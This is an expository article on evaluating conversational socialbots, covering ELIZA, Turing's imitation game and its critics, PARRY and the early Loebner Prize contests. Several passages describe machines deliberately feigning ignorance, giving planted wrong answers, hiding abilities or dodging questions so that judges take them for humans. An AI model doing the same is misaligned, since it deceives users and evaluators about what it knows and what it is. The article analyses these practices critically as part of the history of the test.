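# Judging conversational socialbots: human-likeness, user experience and the Turing test

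## Socialbots and the two standards for judging them

A socialbot is a computer program that holds social conversations with people on any subject, with no set task to complete. It is a kind of dialogue system, the general term for programs that converse with people in text or speech. There are two rival standards for judging a socialbot. One is that people cannot tell it from a human being, and the other is that the person talking to it enjoys the conversation and gets something from it.

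This sense of "socialbot" comes from Amazon. In September 2016, the company announced the Alexa Prize, a 2.5-million-dollar competition in which university teams built programs to chat with users of its voice assistant, Alexa (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, *Conversational AI*, 2018). The public could talk to the entries from May 2017. Because "chatbot" had no agreed meaning, the organisers chose "socialbot" for a program that can talk about the range of topics common in social conversation (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, 2017).

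Security researchers were already using the word "socialbot" in a different sense. *The Socialbot Network* (2011), by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, defines a socialbot as a program that controls an account on a social network and mimics a real user. Such a program is useful to its owner only if it passes for a person. Fake accounts are a separate subject with their own literature.

### Why a chat is harder to score than a booking

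A task-oriented system is a dialogue system built for a specific job, such as reserving a table or a flight. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the classic design in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. The designer creates a form, called a frame, with slots for all the information the system needs. For a flight, these are the two cities, the date and the time. The program asks the user questions until every slot is full, then searches a database and reports the result.

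Scoring such a system is easy, at least in principle. The task success rate is the percentage of conversations that end with the right flight booked or the right event on the calendar. A finer measure is the slot error rate for a sentence, which is the number of slots that the system added, dropped or filled wrongly, divided by the number of slots in the correct reading. Suppose a user wants an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in room Gates 104, and the system gets the person and the room right but records the time as 11:30. One slot in three is wrong, so the rate is 1/3.

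None of this applies to a socialbot. Someone who mentions a strange dream has not asked for anything, so there is no form to fill in and no point at which the job is done. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022), written for the US National Science Foundation, replaces task success with broader qualities, such as whether the conversation is engaging and coherent. Sensible people may judge these qualities differently.

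Automatic scoring is also difficult because almost any remark has many good replies. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of a speaker who mentions a break-in. "When was the break-in?", "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt" are all reasonable responses. If a scorer has only the first as its model answer and counts shared words, it marks down the other two, because the question about theft shares one word with the model answer and the question about injuries shares none. "I don't know" can score rather well because its words are very common, although few people would consider it a good reply.

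Using human raters avoids the word-counting, but according to the workshop report, the raters' subjectivity, along with ambiguous instructions, produces scores that other researchers cannot reproduce.

The line between the two kinds of system has blurred. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, note that modern systems have features of both, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT may plan a trip for somebody and then keep them company for an hour. "Socialbot" now often describes a use more than a type of program, and any program used this way raises the same scoring difficulty, whatever its original purpose.

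### ELIZA

The most famous early socialbot ran on very little machinery. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s for people to converse with by typewriter. As Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, sets out, the program scanned each sentence for a keyword. Every keyword came with patterns for taking a sentence apart and templates for assembling a reply from the pieces. This pattern and template deal with the sentence "It seems that you hate me":

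```
(0 YOU 0 ME)
(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)
```

A 0 stands for any number of words, so the pattern splits the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The 3 in the template stands for the third part, so the output is "What makes you think I hate you". The procedure doesn't use the meaning of "hate", and it would work the same way on "It seems that you envy me".

A few refinements kept the replies from looking mechanical. Keywords were ranked, so in "I know everybody laughed at me", the program responded to "everybody" rather than "I". Weizenbaum thought that people who talk about everybody usually have somebody in mind, so the reply was "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program also used every template for a pattern before repeating one. When a sentence contained no keyword, it gave a stock remark such as "Please go on" or "I see", or returned to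 something the user had typed earlier.

Much of the effect came from the setting. Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws patients out by reflecting their own statements back at them. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum was clear that speakers supplied this assumption themselves, along with all the insight and background knowledge they credited to ELIZA.

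Some of Weizenbaum's subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. But people could become involved with the program without believing it was human. Jurafsky and Martin recount that users had very personal conversations with ELIZA and asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they typed. They also point to work by Reeves and Nass in the 1990s, which found that people respond to computers much as they respond to one another, even when they know they are dealing with a computer.

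This tendency to see understanding in a simple program's output is called the ELIZA effect. It is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to nonhuman things. It makes any socialbot harder to judge, because a judge may mistake a crude program for a person and a satisfied user may praise the program for sympathy that the user only imagined.

Weizenbaum also saw that seeming human could conflict with being useful. He wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. To learn from its users, a program must instead show them where it has failed to understand, so that they can correct it. He considered this change of objective necessary for making a program like ELIZA an effective means of communication.

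### How a language model produces a reply

Most socialbots now run on large language models, so nobody writes their replies in advance. A large language model is a neural network, essentially a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the next word after "So long and thanks for" has a probability of 0.44 of being "all" and 0.33 of being "the". The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The text it starts from is called the prompt. In a conversation, this contains what both sides have written so far, usually preceded by a system prompt that sets the model's role and tone without appearing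 in the user's own text (Jurafsky and Martin, *Large Language Models*, 2026). The adjustable numbers are set by training in four stages. Pretraining adjusts them to make the network better at predicting the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Instruction tuning does the same with examples of instructions and suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of replies, from which a person or another model has chosen the better one, and makes replies like the chosen one more likely. The last stage trains the model on problems with checkable answers to improve its reasoning. The resulting replies largely reflect how people write, but also to some extent what people like to read.

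### Two standards and four properties

In a Turing test, a judge converses with hidden parties and must say which is human and which is a machine. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, proposed the original version in 1950. Its standard is indistinguishability, meaning that a system succeeds if judges cannot reliably tell it from a person.

The other standard is the user's experience. A system succeeds to the extent that people enjoy talking to it and get something from the conversation. The Alexa Prize organisers chose a version of this standard, and Ram and colleagues write that they decided against making the Turing test the focus of their evaluation. Users knew they were talking to a machine, since every entry opened by introducing itself as an Alexa Prize socialbot, and the aim was for them to have the best conversations they could. Users rated the conversation when it ended.

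A program can meet the indistinguishability standard in full by conversing exactly like a bored stranger, because the standard only compares the system with a person, however dull. The experience standard doesn't require a human for comparison or hiding that the system is a machine. It is weaker in that "enjoy" and "get something from" are vague, and a user can do one without the other.

Descriptions of chatbots as "natural" or "human-like" tend to conflate several things, including resembling a person and being mistaken for one. Human-likeness is the degree to which a system's conversation resembles a person's. It can be high even when users know they are talking to a machine, as with a voice assistant that hesitates and makes jokes. A system is mistaken for a person when a judge or user falsely believes that a human is typing. Such a mistake doesn't prove that the system is very human-like,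 because the judge may have seen only three short replies.

User experience in the narrow sense is what the conversation is like for the person having it, and researchers usually measure it by asking that person for a rating. Some studies already score it separately from human-likeness. In a 2019 study by See and colleagues, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, people chatted with a program for six turns and then rated it on eight qualities, with separate questions about how human it seemed and how much they had enjoyed talking to it.

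Another consideration is benefit to the user. The short-term benefit is usefulness, or whether the user got what they came for. The long-term benefit is wellbeing, or how the user's life goes over weeks or months, including mood, loneliness and contact with other people. A rating at the end of a chat may be decent evidence of usefulness, if the user is in a position to know, but it provides very little evidence of wellbeing because the user gives it before those weeks or months have passed.

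### One question, two replies

Suppose a user chatting about old light bulbs asks at what temperature tungsten melts. Hardly anyone knows this offhand. The socialbot could reply "no idea, sorry" or give the correct answer, "3,422 degrees Celsius".

The first reply is better by the standard of indistinguishability. Most people would answer in much the same way, so it gives a judge no grounds for suspicion, whereas a judge might expect an instant and exact figure from a machine. The second reply is better by the standard of experience because it answers the user's question. A designer who cares only about indistinguishability therefore has a reason to make the program withhold an answer it could easily give. Venkatesh and colleagues make a related point against using the Turing test for socialbots. They think it unreasonable to want the same responses from a program as from a person, given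 how much knowledge the program has at its disposal, and they add that a program may converse differently from people and still be good at conversation.

A confident but wrong reply of "2,800 degrees" can please a user while leaving them misinformed. A user who does not check the figure will probably be as satisfied as with the right one, and may well give the conversation the same rating.

Which of the first two replies gives the better experience also depends on what the user wants. Venkatesh and colleagues observe that some people who talk to socialbots expect accurate answers to their questions, while others just want a friendly presence that listens. Someone who wants a listener may have brought up tungsten mainly to keep the conversation going. For that person, "no idea, sorry, why do you ask?" could be the better reply by both standards.

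## What Turing proposed and what the test can show

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. Answering the question directly would require defining "machine" and "think". If those definitions had to follow ordinary usage, he wrote, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He wanted a closely related but much less ambiguous question.

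### The party game

The first version of Turing's game has three human players. A man and a woman are in one room, and an interrogator in another room asks them questions. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, for instance, he may claim that it is shingled (a short women's cut of the period) and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that the other player is lying, but the man can type the same thing.

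A machine then takes the man's part. Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as when the players are a man and a woman.

Turing's wording doesn't make clear whom the machine has to imitate. Some commentators conclude that it must pass for a woman, because the man had to do so in the original game. Copeland (2004), introducing the paper in the collection *The Essential Turing*, finds this unlikely, because Turing later gives the other part to a man and elsewhere describes the machine as pretending to be a man. In Copeland's view, the original game matters because it sets the score the machine should match. If men fool the interrogator in 40 games out of 100 (an invented figure, since Turing gave none), the machine should do so in about 40 as well.

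The players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter link between the rooms, so that their voices don't give them away. The interrogator cannot see or touch them either. Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. He saw no point in penalising a machine because it could not win a beauty contest, or a man because he could not outrun an aeroplane. Typed questions could still cover almost any field of human endeavour. The restriction suits a test of thinking, but it is less suited to judging a socialbot, because users of a voice assistant hear its voice, which may be much of what they like or dislike about it.

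### The criterion and the forecast

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. This prediction was not part of the test, but organisers of later contests treated it as a pass mark, passing any program that fooled 30% of the judges.

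The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes Turing's test from his prediction. Turing fixed the length of the conversation and the percentage of correct identifications only to make his prediction, and both can be changed. The test could therefore be a good one even if his prediction about the year 2000 was badly wrong.

A machine can also fulfil the forecast without meeting the criterion. If men fool the interrogators in 40 games out of 100 and a machine fools them in 30, the machine fulfils the forecast because the interrogators are right 70% of the time, but it does not meet the criterion because it fools them less often than the men did.

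Turing expected machines to take much longer to pass the full test. In a 1952 radio discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* in IEEE Spectrum. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber also reads the 1950 forecast as being about a weaker test, according to Rapaport's review of Shieber's 2004 anthology, *The Turing Test*.

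### The wrong sum

Turing's sample questions show how he imagined the game. In one, the interrogator asks the witness (Turing's word for a hidden party) to add 34957 to 70764. The witness waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, which is one a person could make by forgetting to carry a 1 into the hundreds column.

If the witness is a machine, the delay and the error are both part of the pretence. Turing makes this explicit later in the paper, in reply to the objection that machines cannot make mistakes and that an interrogator could therefore unmask one with a few sums. A machine programmed for the game, he answers, "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". A machine that can choose a plausible wrong answer can presumably find the right one too, so it does better in the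 game by hiding an ability. This goes further than feigning ignorance about tungsten, because the interrogator gets a wrong answer.

Turing recognised that the game could be criticised for weighting the odds against the machine. A man who pretended to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. A machine, in turn, might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing considered this objection very strong, but he replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well anyway.

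Under this objection, therefore, failing the test would prove little, but passing would still count in a machine's favour. Copeland describes success in the game as arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as breathing unaided is sufficient but not necessary for being alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so loses when the interrogator asks whether it is a machine. The Alexa Prize socialbots would also have failed, however good their conversation, because they introduced themselves as socialbots.

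### The 1952 version

Turing described the test somewhat differently in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. A jury replaces the single interrogator, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. Jurors may say anything they like, and their questions, like those in a law court, need not really be questions. The machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. Proudfoot also quotes Turing as saying that he did not want to define thinking and saw no need for the speakers to agree on a definition.

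In this version the jury judges one witness at a time. Turing noticed that jurors who expect a machine could simply say "machine" every time, so he wanted each jury to judge quite a number of times, sometimes with a real man at the other end. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, regards this as another way to force the judge to make a real choice, as the side-by-side comparison does in the 1950 paper.

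### One witness or two

Researchers now use both of Turing's designs. In a three-party test, like his 1950 version, the interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side and says which is the human. In a two-party test, like his 1952 version, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is a human or a machine. The three-party test is generally harder for the machine to pass.

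Part of the reason is that the interrogator can compare the two witnesses. Suppose an interrogator accepts anything above 5 out of 10 for human-likeness as human, and would give a machine 6 and a person 8. The machine would pass a two-party test, but in a three-party test the interrogator would pick the person. The interrogator can also put the same question to both witnesses and see how a person answers it.

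The base rate, the share of witnesses that are machines, also matters. In a three-party test the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine, but in a two-party test the interrogator may not know how common machines are. An interrogator who assumes that most witnesses are human will judge a poor machine to be human, while a very suspicious one will reject a perfect machine and many people too. A machine's score in a two-party test therefore means little unless one knows how often the same interrogators judged real people to be human. A three-party test has a natural reference point, because the machine's win rate (the share of games in which interrogators pick it as the human) will be about 50% if they cannot tell the difference at all.

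A simple statistical model gives a rough idea of how much the comparison helps. In this model, each witness's impression of human-likeness varies between conversations along a bell curve, and people average one standard deviation higher than the machine. In a two-party test with equal numbers of humans and machines, the interrogator does best by judging a witness human when the impression is above the midpoint between the two averages. This identifies either kind of witness correctly 69% of the time. In a three-party test, the interrogator picks whichever witness seemed more human. The difference between the two impressions averages one standard deviation, with a spread of √2 standard deviations, so the interrogator correctly picks the person 76% of the time. The same machine would therefore narrowly meet Turing's 70% mark in a two-party test but miss it in a three-party one.

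This advantage depends on the human witness making an effort, as the woman does in Turing's game. If the witness types one-word answers, a machine may win by seeming livelier.

ELIZA's success with some of its users did not count as passing the Turing test because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a machine must repeatedly withstand questioning by someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine.

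### What a pass would prove

Even if a machine clearly passed a long three-party test, the result would directly show only that its typed words resemble a person's. Philosophers disagree about whether passing would also show that the machine is intelligent.

Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that "net results" of this kind are not enough. He argued that playing one game well is only one accomplishment, and that a machine with the same output as a person may lack something essential to thought. According to Rapaport, Gunderson also considered the game too easy.

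The best answer is that conversation is hardly a single trick. Turing had already answered a similar objection from Jefferson, who wanted a machine to write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing imagined an examiner questioning a poet whose sonnet compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the poet says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the poet explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A machine could recite a sonnet from a recording, but it could not answer these questions that way.

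A machine might still pass the test while lacking something that thinking requires. Turing replied that nobody can observe another person's thoughts either, and that people rely on the polite convention that everyone thinks. It is fair to ask that machines be judged by the same standard, although a critic could limit the convention to people because they have similar brains. Shieber answered the charge that the game is too easy by pointing to the trouble computational linguists had had with ordinary language. That argument was stronger in 2004 than it is now that language models converse fluently.

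Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, made a more specific objection by describing a machine that would pass the test although hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Its programmers have filled a table with sensible replies to anything that could be said at any point in a conversation of up to an hour, perhaps using the replies that Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the stored reply. It would do as well in the test as Aunt Bertha, yet Block credits it with the intelligence of a toaster. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same idea in 1956.

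One reply is that no such table could exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a calculation by Drew McDermott that a table for a conversation of 50 exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. Copeland adds that an imaginary machine can refute only a definition of thinking, which has to hold in every possible world. Turing offered no definition and needed only the claim that whatever passes the test in the actual world thinks.

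This rules out the giant table, but some much smaller mechanism might still produce the right replies without thought. A language model, with its billions of stored numbers, is far too small to be Block's table, so anyone who denies that it thinks needs a different argument.

Robert French, by contrast, accepts that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but doubts that any machine could pass without having lived as people do. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) argues that an interrogator could expose a machine that hadn't by asking "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations people build up over a lifetime. For example, the interrogator could ask whether an invented word would be a better name for a biscuit or a disinfectant. Most people would have an opinion, but few could explain it. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, maintains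 that such questions can reveal even physical differences between the witnesses. In French's view, this would make the test virtually useless, because it would detect only a specifically human kind of intelligence.

French also suggested measuring whether a witness recognises a word faster after seeing a related one, as people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the organisers can hide response times, just as they already hide voices. Questions about associations are harder to exclude. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, claimed that a program without a body could answer them with statistics. Turney's program searched 350 million web pages for words that occurred together. French's rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reported that the program failed on even simple examples because it could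 not handle context or the relations between words. The rejoinder added that a clever interrogator would unmask the computer anyway.

Turney's general idea looks stronger now that language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it written by people with ordinary human lives. There is still no agreement that French was wrong. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people think language models have passed the test and show signs of intelligence, some think they have passed without being intelligent, and others deny that they have passed.

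### Shieber's statistical defence

Shieber concedes that Block's lookup-table machine is conceivable, so a pass does not logically guarantee intelligence. He argues that a pass can still be overwhelming statistical evidence of intelligence. He bases this argument on the interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which one party tests another's claim with randomly chosen challenges. Each success makes it less likely that the other party is just lucky.

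Shieber explains how a Turing test can rule out luck by comparing it to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red region of unknown size. If 75 darts out of 100 land in the red, the region very probably covers more than half the board. The board stands for every possible line of questioning, and the red region for those to which the machine responds sensibly. Suppose a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it can respond sensibly to more than half of them, and the judges pass it if it does so in more than 75% of *k* tests. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

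Block's table has the capacity, so Shieber rules it out by its size. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each extra character. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, takes an estimate that the universe can store at most about 10^120 bits and generously rounds it up to 10^200. A table of all plausible conversations of about 670 characters, or some 140 words, would fill even that. Those words take less than a minute to say, so a machine that can converse for longer on any subject is not relying on such a table.

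The figures assume that the tests are a random and independent sample of everything an interrogator might say. Interrogators who keep to hobbies and the weather sample only a small part of that range. Someone who only reads the transcript cannot tell whether the interrogator avoided the machine's weak spots, a problem Shieber compares to a "cooked demo". He also gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Shieber claims only to have answered Block. A critic can accept that a machine has a general capacity for sensible replies and still agree with Gunderson that this does not amount to intelligence.

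Even a completely successful defence would not make the test a good measure of conversation. In Shieber's argument, "sensible" means whatever the judge accepts as human, and he notes that a reply can be sensible in the everyday sense and still give a machine away by being stilted. The interrogator's verdict does not record whether the conversation was enjoyable or useful. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator first asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the witness replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." This reply helps the witness pass as human, but it does not fulfil the interrogator's request.

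## Contests in passing for human, from PARRY to Eugene Goostman

For about twenty years after Turing's paper, people argued about his test without running it. In the early 1970s, Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, ran what was probably the first controlled experiment modelled on it. Annual contests began in 1991.

### PARRY

Colby's program, PARRY, simulated a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. Colby theorized that a paranoid person listens first for signs that the other speaker means harm, so PARRY checked each sentence for patterns its programmers had classed as hostile, friendly or neutral. An insult raised a number for anger, a threat raised one for fear, and a third number, for mistrust, rose with both. These numbers and the topic determined which list of ready-made replies the program used. If anger was high and fear and mistrust were moderate, PARRY might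 answer an insult with "Do you know what you are doing?"

In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists each interview PARRY and a real patient by teletype, without telling them that a program was involved. They then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interviewee was the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. Because psychiatrists might know patients well but not computers, Colby and Hilf also put the question to 100 computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right, so both groups did about as well as chance.

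PARRY's judges could not ask any questions, and the interviewers had no reason to try to detect a machine. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if judges who knew both psychiatry and computing interviewed it themselves.

The choice of patient also helped PARRY pass for human. In one transcript, the doctor asks how the patient likes the hospital, and PARRY answers, "I don't communicate very much with others." This would be a strange reply from most people, but a psychiatrist can read it as a symptom. Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing a simulation of an autistic child that never responded, and so needed only a typewriter with no computer attached.

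A later experiment by Colby's own group supports this criticism. In *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes* (1973), Colby and Hilf describe a version of PARRY that gave the program's usual replies at random. They sent transcripts to 200 psychiatrists, and 34 of the 69 who replied (49%) picked out the machine. The psychiatrists were no better at spotting random replies than PARRY's real ones.

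The judges did notice differences when Colby and Hilf asked them to rate particular traits. The random version of PARRY seemed more bizarre and more disordered in its thinking than the ordinary one. The ordinary version seemed to understand language worse than real patients, and its average rating for delusions was 1.51, against 3.06 for the patients. Colby and Hilf concluded that asking judges to identify the machine was too coarse a test to show a programmer what to improve.

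### The first Loebner contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had considered writing a conversational program and realised he would have nowhere to prove it could pass Turing's test. He set up the Loebner Prize in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts. It offered $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted test and a much smaller sum every year for the most human-like entry. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, which included Weizenbaum and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

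The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. Shieber, one of its referees, gives the fullest account in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The committee knew no program of the time could cope with Turing's conditions, so it gave each witness a single topic, such as Burgundy wines or Shakespeare. It also told the judges to talk as they would to any stranger, without "trickery or guile".

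The organisers found the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computers. According to Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, applicants had a trial chat with ELIZA on a laptop with no cables connecting it to anything, and more than half said they had been talking to a human. Quine nevertheless told The Harvard Crimson (1991) the day before the contest that he didn't think anybody would be fooled.

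Six programs and two people took part. The organisers had planned for four people, but some of the rented computers did not work, and the resulting delay cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human-like and drew a line across the ranking to separate the machines from the people. The average rank decided the prize, and the line was only for information.

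Both people ranked above all the programs. The winning program was PC Therapist, by Joseph Weintraub, who ran a small software company in New York. Five of the ten judges classed it as human, which led to headlines about a computer that had fooled half the panel. Colby's entry, which discussed relationship problems, fooled two judges, and a program imitating a seven-year-old fooled one.

In all, the judges took a program for a person in 8 of 60 judgements, or 13%, and even this may be too high. The organisers had said that at least two witnesses would be human, and after the breakdown exactly two were. A judge who took one of them for a machine therefore had to call at least one program human. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who organised the contest, accepted that this could account for two of the mistakes.

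Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. (The host museum's newsletter, The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992), gives the number as two.) At least one of them reasoned that no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Her knowledge made her a very good partner for discussing the plays, but it counted against her in the test. By Shieber's count, the judges still rated the two people as human in 17 of 20 judgements (85%), compared with 50% for PC Therapist.

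### How whimsy won

Weintraub had given "whimsical conversation" as the topic of his program, PC Therapist. As Shieber points out, this is a style and not a topic, and it made the program almost impossible to expose. A program whose topic is wine fails if it talks nonsense, but nonsense was to be expected from PC Therapist, and any reply that happened to make sense counted in its favour.

The program used keywords, as ELIZA had, and a large stock of quotations. When one judge typed "Probably", it answered, "Probably no invention came more easily to man than heaven." It also repeated the judges' sentences with the pronouns switched, often ungrammatically. When asked for a joke to lift the clouds, it made a remark about the weather and asked why the judge needed to tell it about being ready for some fun.

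Epstein told Discover (1992) that society tolerates nonsense from wise men, poets and the mentally ill, and still accepts them as human. This tolerance may explain the program's score, but one judge told the program that PacMan had been more intellectually exciting.

Shieber thought Weintraub had used a loophole elegantly and deserved to win. He called the trick "PARRY's finesse", because Colby had also given a program a character whom nobody expects to answer sensibly.

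### Shieber's critique and Loebner's reply

Shieber objected to the prize itself and compared it with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight. Henry Kremer, a British industrialist, offered that prize in 1959 for flying a half-mile figure of eight, and a team won it in 1977. Shieber thought it worked because it had a clear purpose and a task just beyond what engineers could already do.

Shieber could find no such purpose for the Loebner Prize. Its official aim was to further the scientific understanding of complex human behaviour, but the contest was not a controlled experiment. Loebner had reportedly complained that nobody was doing anything about artificial intelligence, but Shieber pointed out that the field's American association had several thousand members. The contest brought publicity, but much of it was misleading. Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing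 test until Dennett threatened to sue. The contest did not serve Turing's purpose either, since success on a single topic is not sufficient evidence of intelligence.

Shieber also argued that the design ruled out a useful result. Conversation does not stay within a topic. If the topic is Washington, a question about the city's zoo seems fair, but the referees could not agree whether a question about marmosets in the zoo was. Someone asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees were unsure whether this was still about Shakespeare. Narrowing the topic also does not make the task much simpler, because a judge can still say almost anything about it.

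The ban on trickery was worse, because it protected the programs from the questions most likely to expose them. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have shown that PC Therapist was a program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program would repeat it later. When told that the rules prohibited this, he suggested asking the same question several times, which they also prohibited.

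Finally, Shieber thought the technology was much too far from the goal for a prize to help. He imagined an annual prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner puts springs on his shoes, and since nobody can invent the wing in a year, later competitors build bigger springs. The research that would eventually lead to flight wins nothing, because it doesn't yet get anyone off the ground.

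As an alternative, he proposed awarding the money for particular discoveries that might contribute to Turing's goal, even if they would not improve a program's score in a test. Specialists would nominate the work, and a committee from several fields would choose the winner. There would be no award in years when nothing deserved one. This would avoid rewarding springs, but it would also replace a public contest with the opinions of a committee.

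Loebner replied in the same journal, *Communications of the ACM*, in 1994. He wrote that his main purpose had been to develop the test itself, which philosophers and scientists had discussed for decades but nobody had formally tried. He argued that running it had raised new questions, and cited the word "lessons" in Shieber's title as proof. He also thought that a guaranteed annual prize gave people time for long-term work, and that weak winners would encourage others to enter. He answered the point about springs by saying that serious work on them might have led to an earlier understanding of stress and strain, and to more comfortable coaches by Mozart's time. He added that the prize was partly a social experiment to see whether one person could get a whole field moving.

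Loebner was right that a contest could teach people something about the test. Dennett still thought so years later, when he wrote in his foreword to Epstein (2008), *Parsing the Turing Test*, that the contests had produced important and unanticipated observations. There is less support for the argument about long-term work. Weintraub won again in 1992 with much the same approach, this time with "men vs. women" as his topic. Academic researchers mostly stayed away, and Salon (2003) described them as loudly boycotting the prize.

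Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to stop holding the contest. Loebner declared Minsky a co-sponsor, pointing out that the contest would end when somebody won the grand prize, so Minsky would owe the winner $100.

### A cleaner, an Australian and a teenager from Leeds

The contest dropped its topic restrictions in 1995, and judges were free to ask trick questions. The judges all worked in the computer industry, most as journalists. Jason Hutchens, an Australian programmer who studied the transcripts, found that the programs did considerably worse than before (*How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, 1997). The contest still had to name a winner, and PC Therapist won for the fourth time.

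Its more interesting rival was a program by Thomas Whalen, who had won in 1994. The program played a university cleaner who read no newspapers and missed prime-time television because he worked nights, which excused a great deal of ignorance. The cleaner also had a story about a boss who wrongly suspected him of stealing a radio, and Whalen hoped the judges would ask about it. When they did, the conversation made fairly good sense. But most judges preferred their own subjects, and then the program could only reply with things like "Huh?" and "I don't know".

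Whalen said he lost because judges tolerated a non sequitur more readily than "I don't know". They agreed that his program had the best-defined personality but gave it no credit for that. Admitting ignorance would have served a real user better than changing the subject, but it hurt the program in the contest.

To show how futile the Loebner Prize contest was, Hutchens gave himself one month, February 1996, to build a program that could win it. The program, HeX, looked for keywords and printed a prepared reply if it had one. If not, it checked for the arithmetic and nonsense words that judges used as traps and answered them with a joke. If it found none, it tried a random sentence generator, and then used one of hundreds of templates to turn the judge's own words into a non sequitur. Hutchens took special care to keep HeX from repeating itself, because he had found that repetition was the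 biggest giveaway. HeX won the 1996 contest, according to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*.

HeX was livelier than PC Therapist, and a user could have had a pleasant minute or two of small talk with it. But it still relied on avoiding questions. When asked what it did, it replied that it knew but refused to tell. Other entrants had found simpler ways to avoid questions. One made his program type so slowly that a judge had time to ask only one or two.

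The whole prize committee resigned, as Loebner (2001) recalled in an email to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Loebner then made the grand prize harder to win by requiring programs to handle sound and images as well as text, but the annual contest continued with text. At the Science Museum in London in October 2001, the programs fooled none of the judges (de Aenlle, *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges*, 2001).

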